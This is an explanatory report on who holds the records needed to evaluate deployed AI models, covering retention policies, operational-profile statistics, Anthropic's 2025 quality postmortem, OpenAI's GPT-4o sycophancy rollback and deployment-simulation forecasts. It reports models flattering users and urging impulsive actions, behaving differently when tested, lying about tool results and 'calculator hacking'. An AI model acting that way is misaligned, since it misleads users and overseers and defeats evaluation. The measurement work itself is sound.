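# Who Holds the Evidence Needed to Evaluate a Deployed AI Model

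## What records a deployed model leaves, and who has them

Deployment evidence consists of the records from real use of an AI model that bear on whether the model works. It includes the conversations, how many there were, and what happened to people afterwards. Anyone who wants to know how often a model goes wrong in practice needs some of these records. Usually no single party has all of them, and outside evaluators tend to have the fewest.

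The developer is the company that trains the model and usually runs it on its own servers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are developers. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or service, and a user is the person who types the question. A regulator is a public authority with legal power over the product or the deployer's industry. An independent evaluator is an auditor, researcher or public body that tests a model and does not answer to its developer. One company can hold several roles. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI, which trains the model behind ChatGPT, runs it and offers the app. Sometimes a separate host, a cloud company, runs another firm's model for paying customers, as Microsoft did with a model from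 the French developer Mistral.

Suppose a hospital answers patients' messages with an assistant built on a developer's model. The hospital is the deployer and the patients are the users. A week after knee surgery, a patient writes that one calf has become sore and swollen. The assistant replies that swelling is normal at this stage and suggests resting the leg. Three days later, a different hospital admits the patient with a blood clot. No one could tell from either the exchange or the admission record alone whether this was a rare miss or whether the assistant misses one clot in five.

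Before releasing a model, developers give it prepared questions or tasks, score the answers and publish some of the scores. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes this testing from monitoring, which it defines as any measurement of a system after it has gone into at least partial operation. Tests before release take place under controlled conditions, while monitoring covers real use, where patients leave out symptoms or ask two things at once, and the same model can answer the same message differently on two occasions. The report treats the two as complements, with findings from real use feeding into the next round of tests. A pre-release test might show the hospital how the model handles a written set of clot cases, and monitoring would show how it handled the hospital's own patients.

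### Six kinds of deployment evidence

A *transcript* is the stored record of one conversation, or of one run by an agent (a model that carries out a task in steps, using software tools). It includes the inputs, outputs and tool calls. The hospital's transcript would contain the patient's message, the reply, and anything the assistant looked up, such as the surgeon's discharge note. A transcript shows what the model did, but often not whether the model was right. The reply about normal swelling seems fine to a reader who doesn't know about the clot.

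*Exposure*, the denominator of any failure rate, is the amount of use, measured in messages, users or (for a driverless car) miles. Missing ten clots in 200 messages about sore calves would be unacceptable, but missing ten in 200,000 might compare well with a tired nurse. The raw total is rarely the right denominator. The hospital needs a count of messages about leg pain after surgery, and a person or program has to sort the transcripts to get it.

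*Outcome data* are records of what happened after the model answered. They are the most direct evidence of harm, but the model doesn't produce them. In the example, a hospital that has never used the assistant has the decisive record, and it has no reason to connect the clot with the assistant.

*System state* covers whatever determined the system's behavior when it answered: the model version, the hidden instructions that precede the user's message, and the filters on inputs and outputs. Evaluators need it to work out where the blame lies. If the hospital had instructed the assistant to avoid alarming patients, that instruction may be at fault rather than the model.

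*Safeguard actions* are refusals, blocked messages and account bans. They are easy to count but hard to interpret, because a rise in blocks could mean more abuse or a more sensitive filter, and the count leaves out any abuse the filter missed.

*Raw reasoning*, also known as chain of thought, is the working text that a model writes before its answer. Developers often withhold it from customers. In the clot case, it could show whether the possibility of a clot came up before the model gave a reassuring reply. It would not be conclusive evidence, because the working text may not reflect everything that shaped the answer.

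### Who holds each kind

Who holds these records depends mainly on where the model runs and what the contract says about storage. An organisation can use the developer's own chat app, or it can connect its software to the model through the developer's programming interface (API). If it uses the API, the developer may store the inputs and outputs for a while. Some customers have a zero data retention agreement, under which the developer generally does not store their inputs and outputs after processing. If a developer has released a model for download, an organisation can also run it without the developer's involvement. In the table, "if saved" marks a record that exists only if the deployer chose to keep it.

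| | Developer's own chat app | Developer's API, with storage | Same API, zero data retention | Downloadable model run by the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Developer; user, for own chats | Developer, for a limited time; deployer, if saved | Deployer, if saved; sometimes developer, for flagged exchanges | Deployer, if saved |
| Exposure | Developer | Developer, across all customers; deployer, for its own service | Developer, as bare usage counts; deployer, for its own service | Deployer, for its own service; nobody, for the total |
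| Outcome data | User, and whoever deals with the consequences | Deployer, user or a third party | Deployer, user or a third party | Deployer, user or a third party |
| System state | Developer | Developer, for model, servers and its own filters; deployer, for its instructions and filters | The same split, but the developer normally keeps no copy of the deployer's instructions | Deployer |
| Safeguard actions | Developer | Developer; deployer, for refusals it receives and its own filters | Developer, with or without the flagged text; deployer, as with storage | Deployer, if it installed any |
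| Raw reasoning | Developer | Developer, while stored; deployer often gets a summary or nothing | Often nobody, once the request is over | Deployer, if saved |

In its own chat app, the developer has nearly all the evidence except what happens after the conversation. Users have some control over how long the developer keeps it. Anthropic's consumer customers can delete a conversation, and the company then removes it from its back-end storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Anthropic keeps data from consumer sessions with its programming tool Claude Code for five years if the user allows it to improve models with them, and for 30 days if not. Zero data retention is a product for businesses. It never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

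The hospital would more likely use the API. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of the automated classifiers that look for misuse. Some of its API features store conversations for longer, until the customer deletes them. Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its strongest models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, which allows for some storage. If the hospital connects the clot with the assistant's reply only six weeks later, the developer has probably deleted its copy, unless an automated system flagged the exchange. Anthropic may keep flagged exchanges for up to two years, but misuse classifiers don't look for messages about a sore calf.

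Under a zero data retention agreement, the developer normally keeps few records. Anthropic still retains the results of its safety classifiers, and if its systems flag an exchange, it may also keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, as it may without such an agreement. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different scheme for flagged traffic. The content stays in storage that the customer controls, automated systems search it for patterns of misuse across several interactions, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. OpenAI also keeps usage counts, because it classes usage statistics and billing information as system data rather than customer content. Under this scheme, OpenAI can count alerts and requests, but to find out whether an alert was justified it has to ask the customer, who may decline.

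Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days' storage for the company's most capable models, though Anthropic has granted some customers temporary exceptions and is introducing an option for customers to hold the stored data themselves. If the hospital has American patient data, it may never need zero data retention, because Anthropic directs such customers to a separate arrangement under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. That arrangement allows storage under encryption and access controls and does not require immediate deletion. A patient or an outside evaluator could not tell which column of the table the hospital is in.

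When the hospital downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer has almost no records of its use. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 report by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, compares OpenAI, which can follow the use of GPT-4 through its API, with Meta, which released Llama 3 for download and has little access to figures on its later use. Stein and colleagues note, however, that many deployers run open models on rented cloud servers, so some host still processes the data and could in principle report on it. Collecting usage data at scale becomes difficult only when the hosts are many small organisations with their own hardware.

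Reselling a developer's closed model through a cloud provider divides the records further. If the hospital obtained Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, Amazon could hold transcripts that Anthropic does not. *Data retention*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a default mode in which AWS may retain data for safety purposes and the model's developer does not receive it.

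### What the developer lacks

Complaints about access to this evidence usually come from outsiders, and reasonably so. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) say that AI companies exclusively own the logs of user interactions, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods used for fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour), and internal evaluation results. That list is accurate enough for models that the developer runs itself, but even there the companies lack the "complete visibility" into how their deployed models behave and fail that the paper attributes to them.

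The developer serves many customers at once, so if a new model version began to give worse answers to medical questions everywhere, it could notice long before any one hospital had enough cases. But it would be judging the answers by how they read. The hospital has perhaps a few hundred messages a month from surgical patients, but it can compare them with readmissions. Pratt and Tanjaya describe the same division in general terms: model providers may lack deployment data, application developers have data that privacy rules and competition discourage them from sharing, and users generate the data on impact. Rao and colleagues, citing the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of developers' disclosures, say that a developer does not know how its model is being used unless a deployer tells it.

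Sometimes nobody has the complete record. Suppose the hospital has zero data retention and saves only the final reply in the patient's file. When the clot is discovered, the hospital has the message, the reply and perhaps the outcome. It may not have kept the discharge note as the assistant retrieved it, and it probably never received the raw reasoning. The developer knows that a request came in and that no filter fired. Even if both sides cooperated fully, they could not reconstruct why the assistant answered as it did. If the same model version is still in service and the hospital still has its old instructions, they could run the message again, but the reply might differ.

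### The degraded Claude answers of 2025

On 17 September 2025, Anthropic closed its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), and published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an unusually frank example of the limits on what a developer can see. Users had begun to report in early August that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only towards the end of the month. The postmortem traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that serves the model. Anthropic denied that it had deliberately lowered quality to save capacity.

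The most widespread bug was a routing fault. From 5 August it sent about 0.8 percent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as before. On 25 August a misconfiguration caused stray Thai or Chinese characters to appear in answers to English questions, and a software update exposed a compiler bug that could make the system discard the most likely next word.

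Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups did not catch the decline. The company acknowledges that its evaluations missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls restrict how and when engineers may look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, and this kept engineers from examining "the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs". The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware, and the compiler bug could affect one request but not an identical one made immediately afterwards. Anthropic says that users' reports of specific changes and examples of odd behaviour helped to isolate the faults.

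This is Anthropic's account of its own mishap, and an outsider would need the company's logs to check the percentages. But the most important parts are against its interest, which makes them easier to believe. They show that a company can store transcripts without being able to use them. Only Anthropic had the traffic data needed to determine that 0.8 or 16 percent of requests had been misrouted. Users had evidence that something was wrong, but connecting that evidence to the traffic data took weeks, even within one company that had a strong incentive to do it.

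The episode also shows that systems serving the same named model can differ in ways an outside evaluator cannot see. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent, or one request in 250,000, on Google's cloud. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 through Google in those weeks would almost certainly have found no problem, which would have been accurate for Google's service. The evaluator would have needed to know about the servers to recognize that the result did not apply to Anthropic's own service. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality tests on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating feedback without giving up users' privacy.

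### What researchers have asked for

By then, policy researchers had been asking for more than a year for such records to be pooled more widely. In *Safe beyond sale*, published in June, Stein and Dunlop (2024) sorted the information by who comes across it: hosts, application providers, users, and affected people, such as a job applicant whose CV a model has screened, who may never use the system themselves. They observed that even developers and hosts have only part of this information.

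Later that year Stein and colleagues developed this into a proposal to governments for "interconnected post-deployment monitoring". They want governments to link different kinds of information, so that an incident report leads back to the use that caused it, and to link the result to a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard or a withdrawal. One of their examples links incident data to the reasoning logs of OpenAI's o1 model. They draw on precedents from several industries, including transport accident investigation and drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, connects doctors' individual observations with effects across the population and can then change a drug's label or take it off the market.

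They also drew up a first list of what to request and from whom. Hosts would report their downtime, as well as the number of users and volume of requests by sector and region. Application developers would report what people use the system for and how far it can operate other software, and would supply anonymised chat logs where users consent. Companies would disclose how many requests they declined and how many accounts they closed, and there would be a system for reporting incidents. They acknowledge that users who know others will read their chats are not a random sample, and that a company that must publish its misuse figures has a reason to detect less misuse.

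Of the six kinds of evidence, the list covers exposure and safeguard actions well. It barely covers system state, for which the closest item is the degree of tool use. A regulator who had every figure on the list for August 2025 would still not have found a routing fault at Anthropic. The list is also weak on outcome data. Stein and colleagues expect these data to come mostly from observation, through incident reports and surveys of affected people, which may work when people recognise that an AI system caused the harm. The patient with the clot would first have to suspect the assistant. Otherwise, somebody would have to match the hospital's transcripts with another hospital's admissions, and the proposal does not explain how.

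Pratt and Tanjaya later asked for much the same and found little of it in place. They reviewed company practice and concluded that developers collect some information on the effects of their models but generally do not share it, though Anthropic's published usage reports were an early exception. They suggested that deployers may be better placed to collect usage data, and developers to combine and publish them. They warned that without agreed responsibilities, each party can say that another is responsible. They wanted governments to have plans for incident monitoring by March 2026 and to be monitoring the use of the most capable models by March 2027.

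Strauss and colleagues made a more direct request. They wanted outside researchers to have standing access to logs and other operating data through a structured interface, probably with legal protection for the companies that provide it. They based part of their case on a count of 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five large companies and six American universities. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities' dealt with high-stakes deployment issues such as medical and financial use, persuasion or misinformation. Lack of data may explain the universities' low figure, but it cannot explain the companies', which Strauss and colleagues attributed to commercial incentives.

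The flow of information between developers and deployers was still an open problem at the workshops NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. One participant asked when a measurement should go up the chain to the developer and when it should go down to the deployer. Rao and colleagues listed the question among the gaps, under the heading of an "immature information sharing ecosystem".

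## Why a test set cannot replace records of real use

An evaluator without these records can still send the model questions and score the answers. But the score depends heavily on which questions the evaluator chooses, and it is hard to choose well without knowing what people ask it.

The failure rate in use is the share of real interactions in which a defined failure occurs, so it depends on which messages people send and in what proportions. Software engineers call this distribution of inputs an *operational profile*. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for assessing language models based on the operational profile. In a follow-up, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), Zhao, one of the co-authors, explains that two groups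 of users can therefore experience different failure rates with the same model.

If the evaluator sorts the messages into K types of use, the average becomes a sum:

$$\text{failure rate in use} = p_1 f_1 + p_2 f_2 + \dots + p_K f_K$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of all messages that belong to type 1, $f_1$ is the share of type 1 messages on which the model fails, and so on for the other types.

Suppose the hospital's assistant answers 100,000 messages a year, and a failure is an answer that a doctor would call dangerous. Late-night questions about medication make up 2 percent of the messages, and the assistant fails on 0.2 percent of them, or 4 of the 2,000. On the other 98,000 messages it fails 0.001 percent of the time, or about once a year. That makes about five dangerous answers a year, or 1 in 20,000, and four of them are answers to late-night medication questions.

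Suppose two evaluators test the same model and grade every answer correctly. One writes a test in which half the questions are late-night medication questions. Given enough questions, the result will be about 1 in 1,000, which is twenty times too high. The other doesn't think to include any medication questions, and that result will be 1 in 100,000, which is five times too low.

Published tests of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, show how much an error rate can depend on the mix of cases. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) had clinicians write 60 case descriptions and asked the service how soon each patient should get care. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52 percent), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. Those 64 responses covered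 only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the service made no such error in 128 responses. Pooling the two sets gives 33 errors in 192 responses (17 percent). Neither percentage is a failure rate in real use, which depends on how many people with each condition consult the service. The researchers could not learn those numbers from the service's answers.

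OpenAI told the trade publication Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". That may well be right, but the evidence of what is typical is in OpenAI's own records, and the published statement included none of it.

### Skewed tests and missing weights

Developers often skew their tests on purpose to find faults and fix them before release. Zhao distinguishes this *debug testing* from *acceptance testing*, which estimates how often a system will fail in its intended use. In a classic study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Zhao calculates that fixing a hundred such faults prevents one failure every fifty years, while fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. The number of faults a test uncovers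 is therefore poor evidence of how often users will encounter one.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) checked how well deliberately hard tests predict what happens after release in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They looked at kinds of disallowed content whose frequency in ChatGPT had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Scores on the hard prompts predicted the direction of the change 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying a uniform sample of real conversations with the new model predicted it 92 percent of the time. The hard prompts also came from real users, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models had failed on them.

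An evaluator can correct a skewed test by measuring the failure rate for each type of use, then weighting each rate by that type's share of real traffic. With weights of 2 and 98 percent, the half-and-half test yields the hospital's true rate of 1 in 20,000. The evaluator can get the failure rates by testing the model, but not the weights, because no amount of testing will show how many patients ask about their pills at midnight.

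If the evaluator knew only that late-night medication questions made up between 0.5 and 10 percent of messages, the overall failure rate could be anything from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 4,800, even if the failure rates for those questions and for all other messages were known exactly. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes carrying such a range through to the final estimate and narrowing it as the usage log grows. The hospital can count its own messages if it saved them. An outside evaluator has to ask the hospital or the developer, or find a public collection of conversations and hope that it resembles the hospital's. Zhao calls such a collection only a proxy until someone establishes how it relates to the use in question.

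Weighting each question type by its correct share of traffic will not give an accurate failure rate if the test questions within a type are unlike the real ones. "What is the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen for an adult?" is a medication question, and so is "took 2 of the white ones at 8 and 2 more just now, im also on the blood thinner, is that ok". If the evaluator writes only tidy questions like the first, the measured failure rate for the type may be close to zero even if the model often fails on questions like the second. Small differences in wording can matter, too. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

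The format of the answer can matter as much as the wording of the question. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on the four emergency descriptions from the ChatGPT Health study. With the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D, the models understated the urgency in 17 percent of responses. When the same cases were written as ordinary patient messages, the models understated it in 21 percent of responses if they had to choose a letter and in 50 percent if they answered in free text.

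Every free-text answer counted as an error had advised same-day care, which the graders placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many answers also told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something the patient had yet to check or report, which a single-exchange test cannot follow up. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the graders scored it, and they did not test ChatGPT Health itself. But an error rate that varies between 17 and 50 percent with the format cannot be used to estimate how often patients receive bad advice.

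### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose the hospital gave an evaluator 3,000 messages drawn at random from its real traffic, which would solve the problem of weights. If the assistant's true failure rate were 1 in 20,000, it would answer all 3,000 safely about six times in seven.

The *rule of three* estimates how high a model's failure rate could still be after it passes every test. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent tests all pass is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 percent when $n$ times $p$ is about 3. So after $n$ tests without a failure, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is no higher than about $3/n$. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported series of operations without complications.

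For the hospital, 3,000 tests without a failure put the failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, a limit twenty times the true rate. By the same arithmetic, the evaluator would need about 60,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one failure, and one failure would still be a very rough basis for estimating the rate.

Targeted testing needs far fewer questions. The assistant fails on 1 in 500 late-night medication questions, so testing 1,500 of them gives the evaluator a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. But someone first has to suspect that these questions are a problem. The evaluator also still has to test the other 98 percent of traffic, where the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure takes about 300,000 tests. If the evaluator runs only 3,000 of those tests and finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate for the whole service stays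 close to 1 in 1,000, even if the evaluator has measured the failure rate on medication questions precisely.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. A hundred questions, each reworded thirty times, make 3,000 tests but may provide much less information than 3,000 separate questions.

Test sets become less adequate as use of a model grows. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of questions, while widely used models answer billions a day. At a billion messages a day, a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 means 50,000 failures every day. A test set of a few thousand questions can miss failures this rare even if its questions come from the same distribution as the real ones.

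Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, found a partial way around this. They estimate the probability that a question produces a bad answer, rather than recording whether it does so once. A question that looks harmless after one try may still have a small chance of producing dangerous instructions. The highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of questions grows, so the researchers could fit a curve to a small set and extend it. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

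That is useful when a test finds no failures and would otherwise give no estimate. But the method assumes that the small set and the large set come from the same distribution. In the misuse experiments, another model wrote both sets, so the assumption held by design. To forecast failures at the hospital, an evaluator would again need a sample of what its patients ask.

### What neither questions nor transcripts reveal

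Some models can detect when they are being tested. If a model is more careful when a question looks like part of an evaluation, the measured failure rate within each type will be too low, and neither more questions nor better weights will correct it. Rao and colleagues list this among the reasons to monitor models after release, and developers have begun to measure how often it happens. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) mentions a precedent for engineered test results, Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which the company programmed its cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. A language model can behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

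Other failures happen after the model has answered. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. Some could consult one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group could use whatever they normally would at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when given the full scenarios directly. People who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, and did worse than the control group.

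The transcripts explain part of the gap. Participants often left out important symptoms, and a relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, depending on the model. The rest of the gap arose when participants left conditions that had come up out of their final answers. A reviewer who checked each transcript for a relevant condition would have passed about two thirds of conversations, even though about two thirds of participants didn't name one in their final answer.

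Medical exam questions and simulated patients, the usual substitutes for real people, did not predict how well people did when using the models. For some scenarios, the models scored above 80 percent on matching exam questions, while fewer than 20 percent of the people using them succeeded. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the participants, and the two sets of results correlated only weakly. The three models are old by now, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing symptoms, but a reviewer still would not know from that what the patient did next.

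Bean and colleagues could measure the loss because they had written the scenarios and knew the right answers. Vadlamani and colleagues note that in ordinary use, the true outcome often becomes known late or not at all.

### When records of use mislead

Records of real use can also lead to false conclusions. Organisations collect them to monitor a service, repair it or satisfy a regulator, but others then read them as if they were collected to compare systems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways in which such data can fail to match the claims people base on them. The paper studies American reporting on driverless cars and leaves open how far its proposals apply elsewhere, but there are plenty of examples of such mismatches with chatbots.

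A *construct mismatch* occurs when the recorded event is a poor measure of the quality being evaluated. For example, the hospital might count how often the assistant refers a patient to a nurse and treat a low count as a good sign. But an assistant that never recognised a blood clot would also refer few patients.

An *exposure mismatch* is a count without a suitable denominator, such as a rise in complaints in a year when use grew even faster.

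A *domain mismatch* occurs when the records come from one setting and the claim concerns another. Williams and colleagues drew most of their data from ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments, and they warn that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. The hospital uses the API, so it cannot assume the same rates apply to its patients.

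*Capture mismatch* concerns which events the system logs, how the organisation defines them and how it handles missing cases. If the hospital adds a button in June for reporting bad answers, reports will rise that month even though the assistant hasn't changed.

The operator usually makes these choices, so the organisation with the fullest evidence often has an interest in the result and may also choose the definitions and the comparison. Lin and colleagues want operators to remain involved in evaluation, because excluding them would make rigorous evaluation impossible for many systems. They propose an *evaluation contract*, a statement of the assumptions behind a claim. It would specify the capability in question, the outcome that represents it, the denominator, the population, how the records arose and who had access to them. The operator would start from the claim and work out which data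 it requires, preferably before the system goes into service, because data that nobody collected at the time may be impossible to recover. The contract would make it easier for outsiders to see which records the operator's conclusion depends on, though it would not give them those records.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had test sets, data from live users and the opinions of expert testers when it updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, in April 2025. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

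The offline tests, which use prepared questions, "generally looked good". They covered areas including mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Running more of the existing tests would therefore not have helped.

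OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use with those of other users. The users seemed to like the new model. Because they were real people asking their own questions, the evidence avoided many of the weaknesses of a test set. But it had a construct mismatch, because people can enjoy agreement that is bad for them. The update had also added user ratings of the same kind as a reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The resulting increase in sycophancy may therefore have improved the model's A/B test results.

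Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against two sets of favourable numbers and chose to launch. It later said this was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including feedback from users, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its post-mortem, OpenAI was candid about its decisions but gave no failure rate, so an outside reader cannot tell how many conversations were affected or how badly.

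OpenAI also said it was seeing more people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. In the formula, this means that a type of use in which sycophancy can be especially harmful made up a larger share of the traffic. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to consider trying some updates on volunteers first.

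## What developers learn from their own logs

OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o gave no failure rate. About a year later, OpenAI researchers published rates for twenty kinds of failure in ChatGPT, along with forecasts of those rates. They made the forecasts by *deployment simulation*, using a new model to replay the openings of past conversations.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues begin with real conversations between users and the deployed model. They pick user messages uniformly at random and delete everything after each one. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. For example, if someone asked ChatGPT in January about a sore calf after surgery, the new model receives the same question, along with any earlier messages in that conversation.

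An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking. The researchers add any that matter to their list and set a fixed grading procedure for each item. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades only the final reply, using written instructions. If it finds a failure in 12 of 100,000 simulated replies, the forecast is 12 per 100,000. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on real replies from the new model and compare the two rates.

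One study covered about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of its twenty categories concern harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime or the reinforcement of delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in hindsight, so GPT-5.4 is the best test. They filed predictions for it with a research registry on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April. By their account, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The final forecasts were therefore blind, but the researchers made them after GPT-5.4 was in use. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026),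 describes the final forecasts simply as pre-registered.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The table shows six of the twenty categories, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool did or found | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
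| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best for the behavior in the first row, lies about tools, which tripled. OpenAI could have known about this increase before release. But the simulation did not predict that GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional reliance two and a half times as often as GPT-5.2.

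In a small sample of 13 large changes, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 (92 percent), and OpenAI's hard prompts predicted 7 (54 percent). Three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties because the models had given no unsafe answers to the extremism prompts, so the scores could not change when the real rate did. Without those three cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. The lead is also smaller when small changes are included, at 20 of 27 against 16 of 27.

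These comparisons use simulated rates for both the new and old models, so any bias common to both simulations cancels out. Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The median *multiplicative error*, the factor by which a forecast differs from the true rate in either direction, was 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

Forecasts and outcomes also correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. This figure makes the forecasts look better than they were, because some failures are always far more common than others. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the forecasts correlate with the outcomes at about 0.88, and GPT-5.2's rates do almost as well, at about 0.87.

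Williams and colleagues formally tested their prediction that the simulation would do better than assuming every rate stays the same. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9.

OpenAI reasonably regards the large changes as the most important to get right, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change, so decision-makers have to rely on the forecast. The simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's actual rates in eight categories. Five moved in the forecast direction. The other three, harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, were forecast to fall but rose.

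In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast of how often this would happen was 21 times too low, the largest error of all. To find the cause, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced the real rates. Any differences came from the replay setup rather than from a change in what users were asking. The researchers suspect that the simulation generated replies through different software from the live service, and say they have since fixed this. If the simulation had matched the live service perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

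Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misalignment the method discovered. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. The automated audit was run in hindsight, but it would have caught the behavior before release. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4's real traffic. Based on about 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit never misses a kind that occurs at least ten times. One success is weak evidence for that assumption. OpenAI says its experiments can measure failures as rare as about 1 in 200,000 messages.

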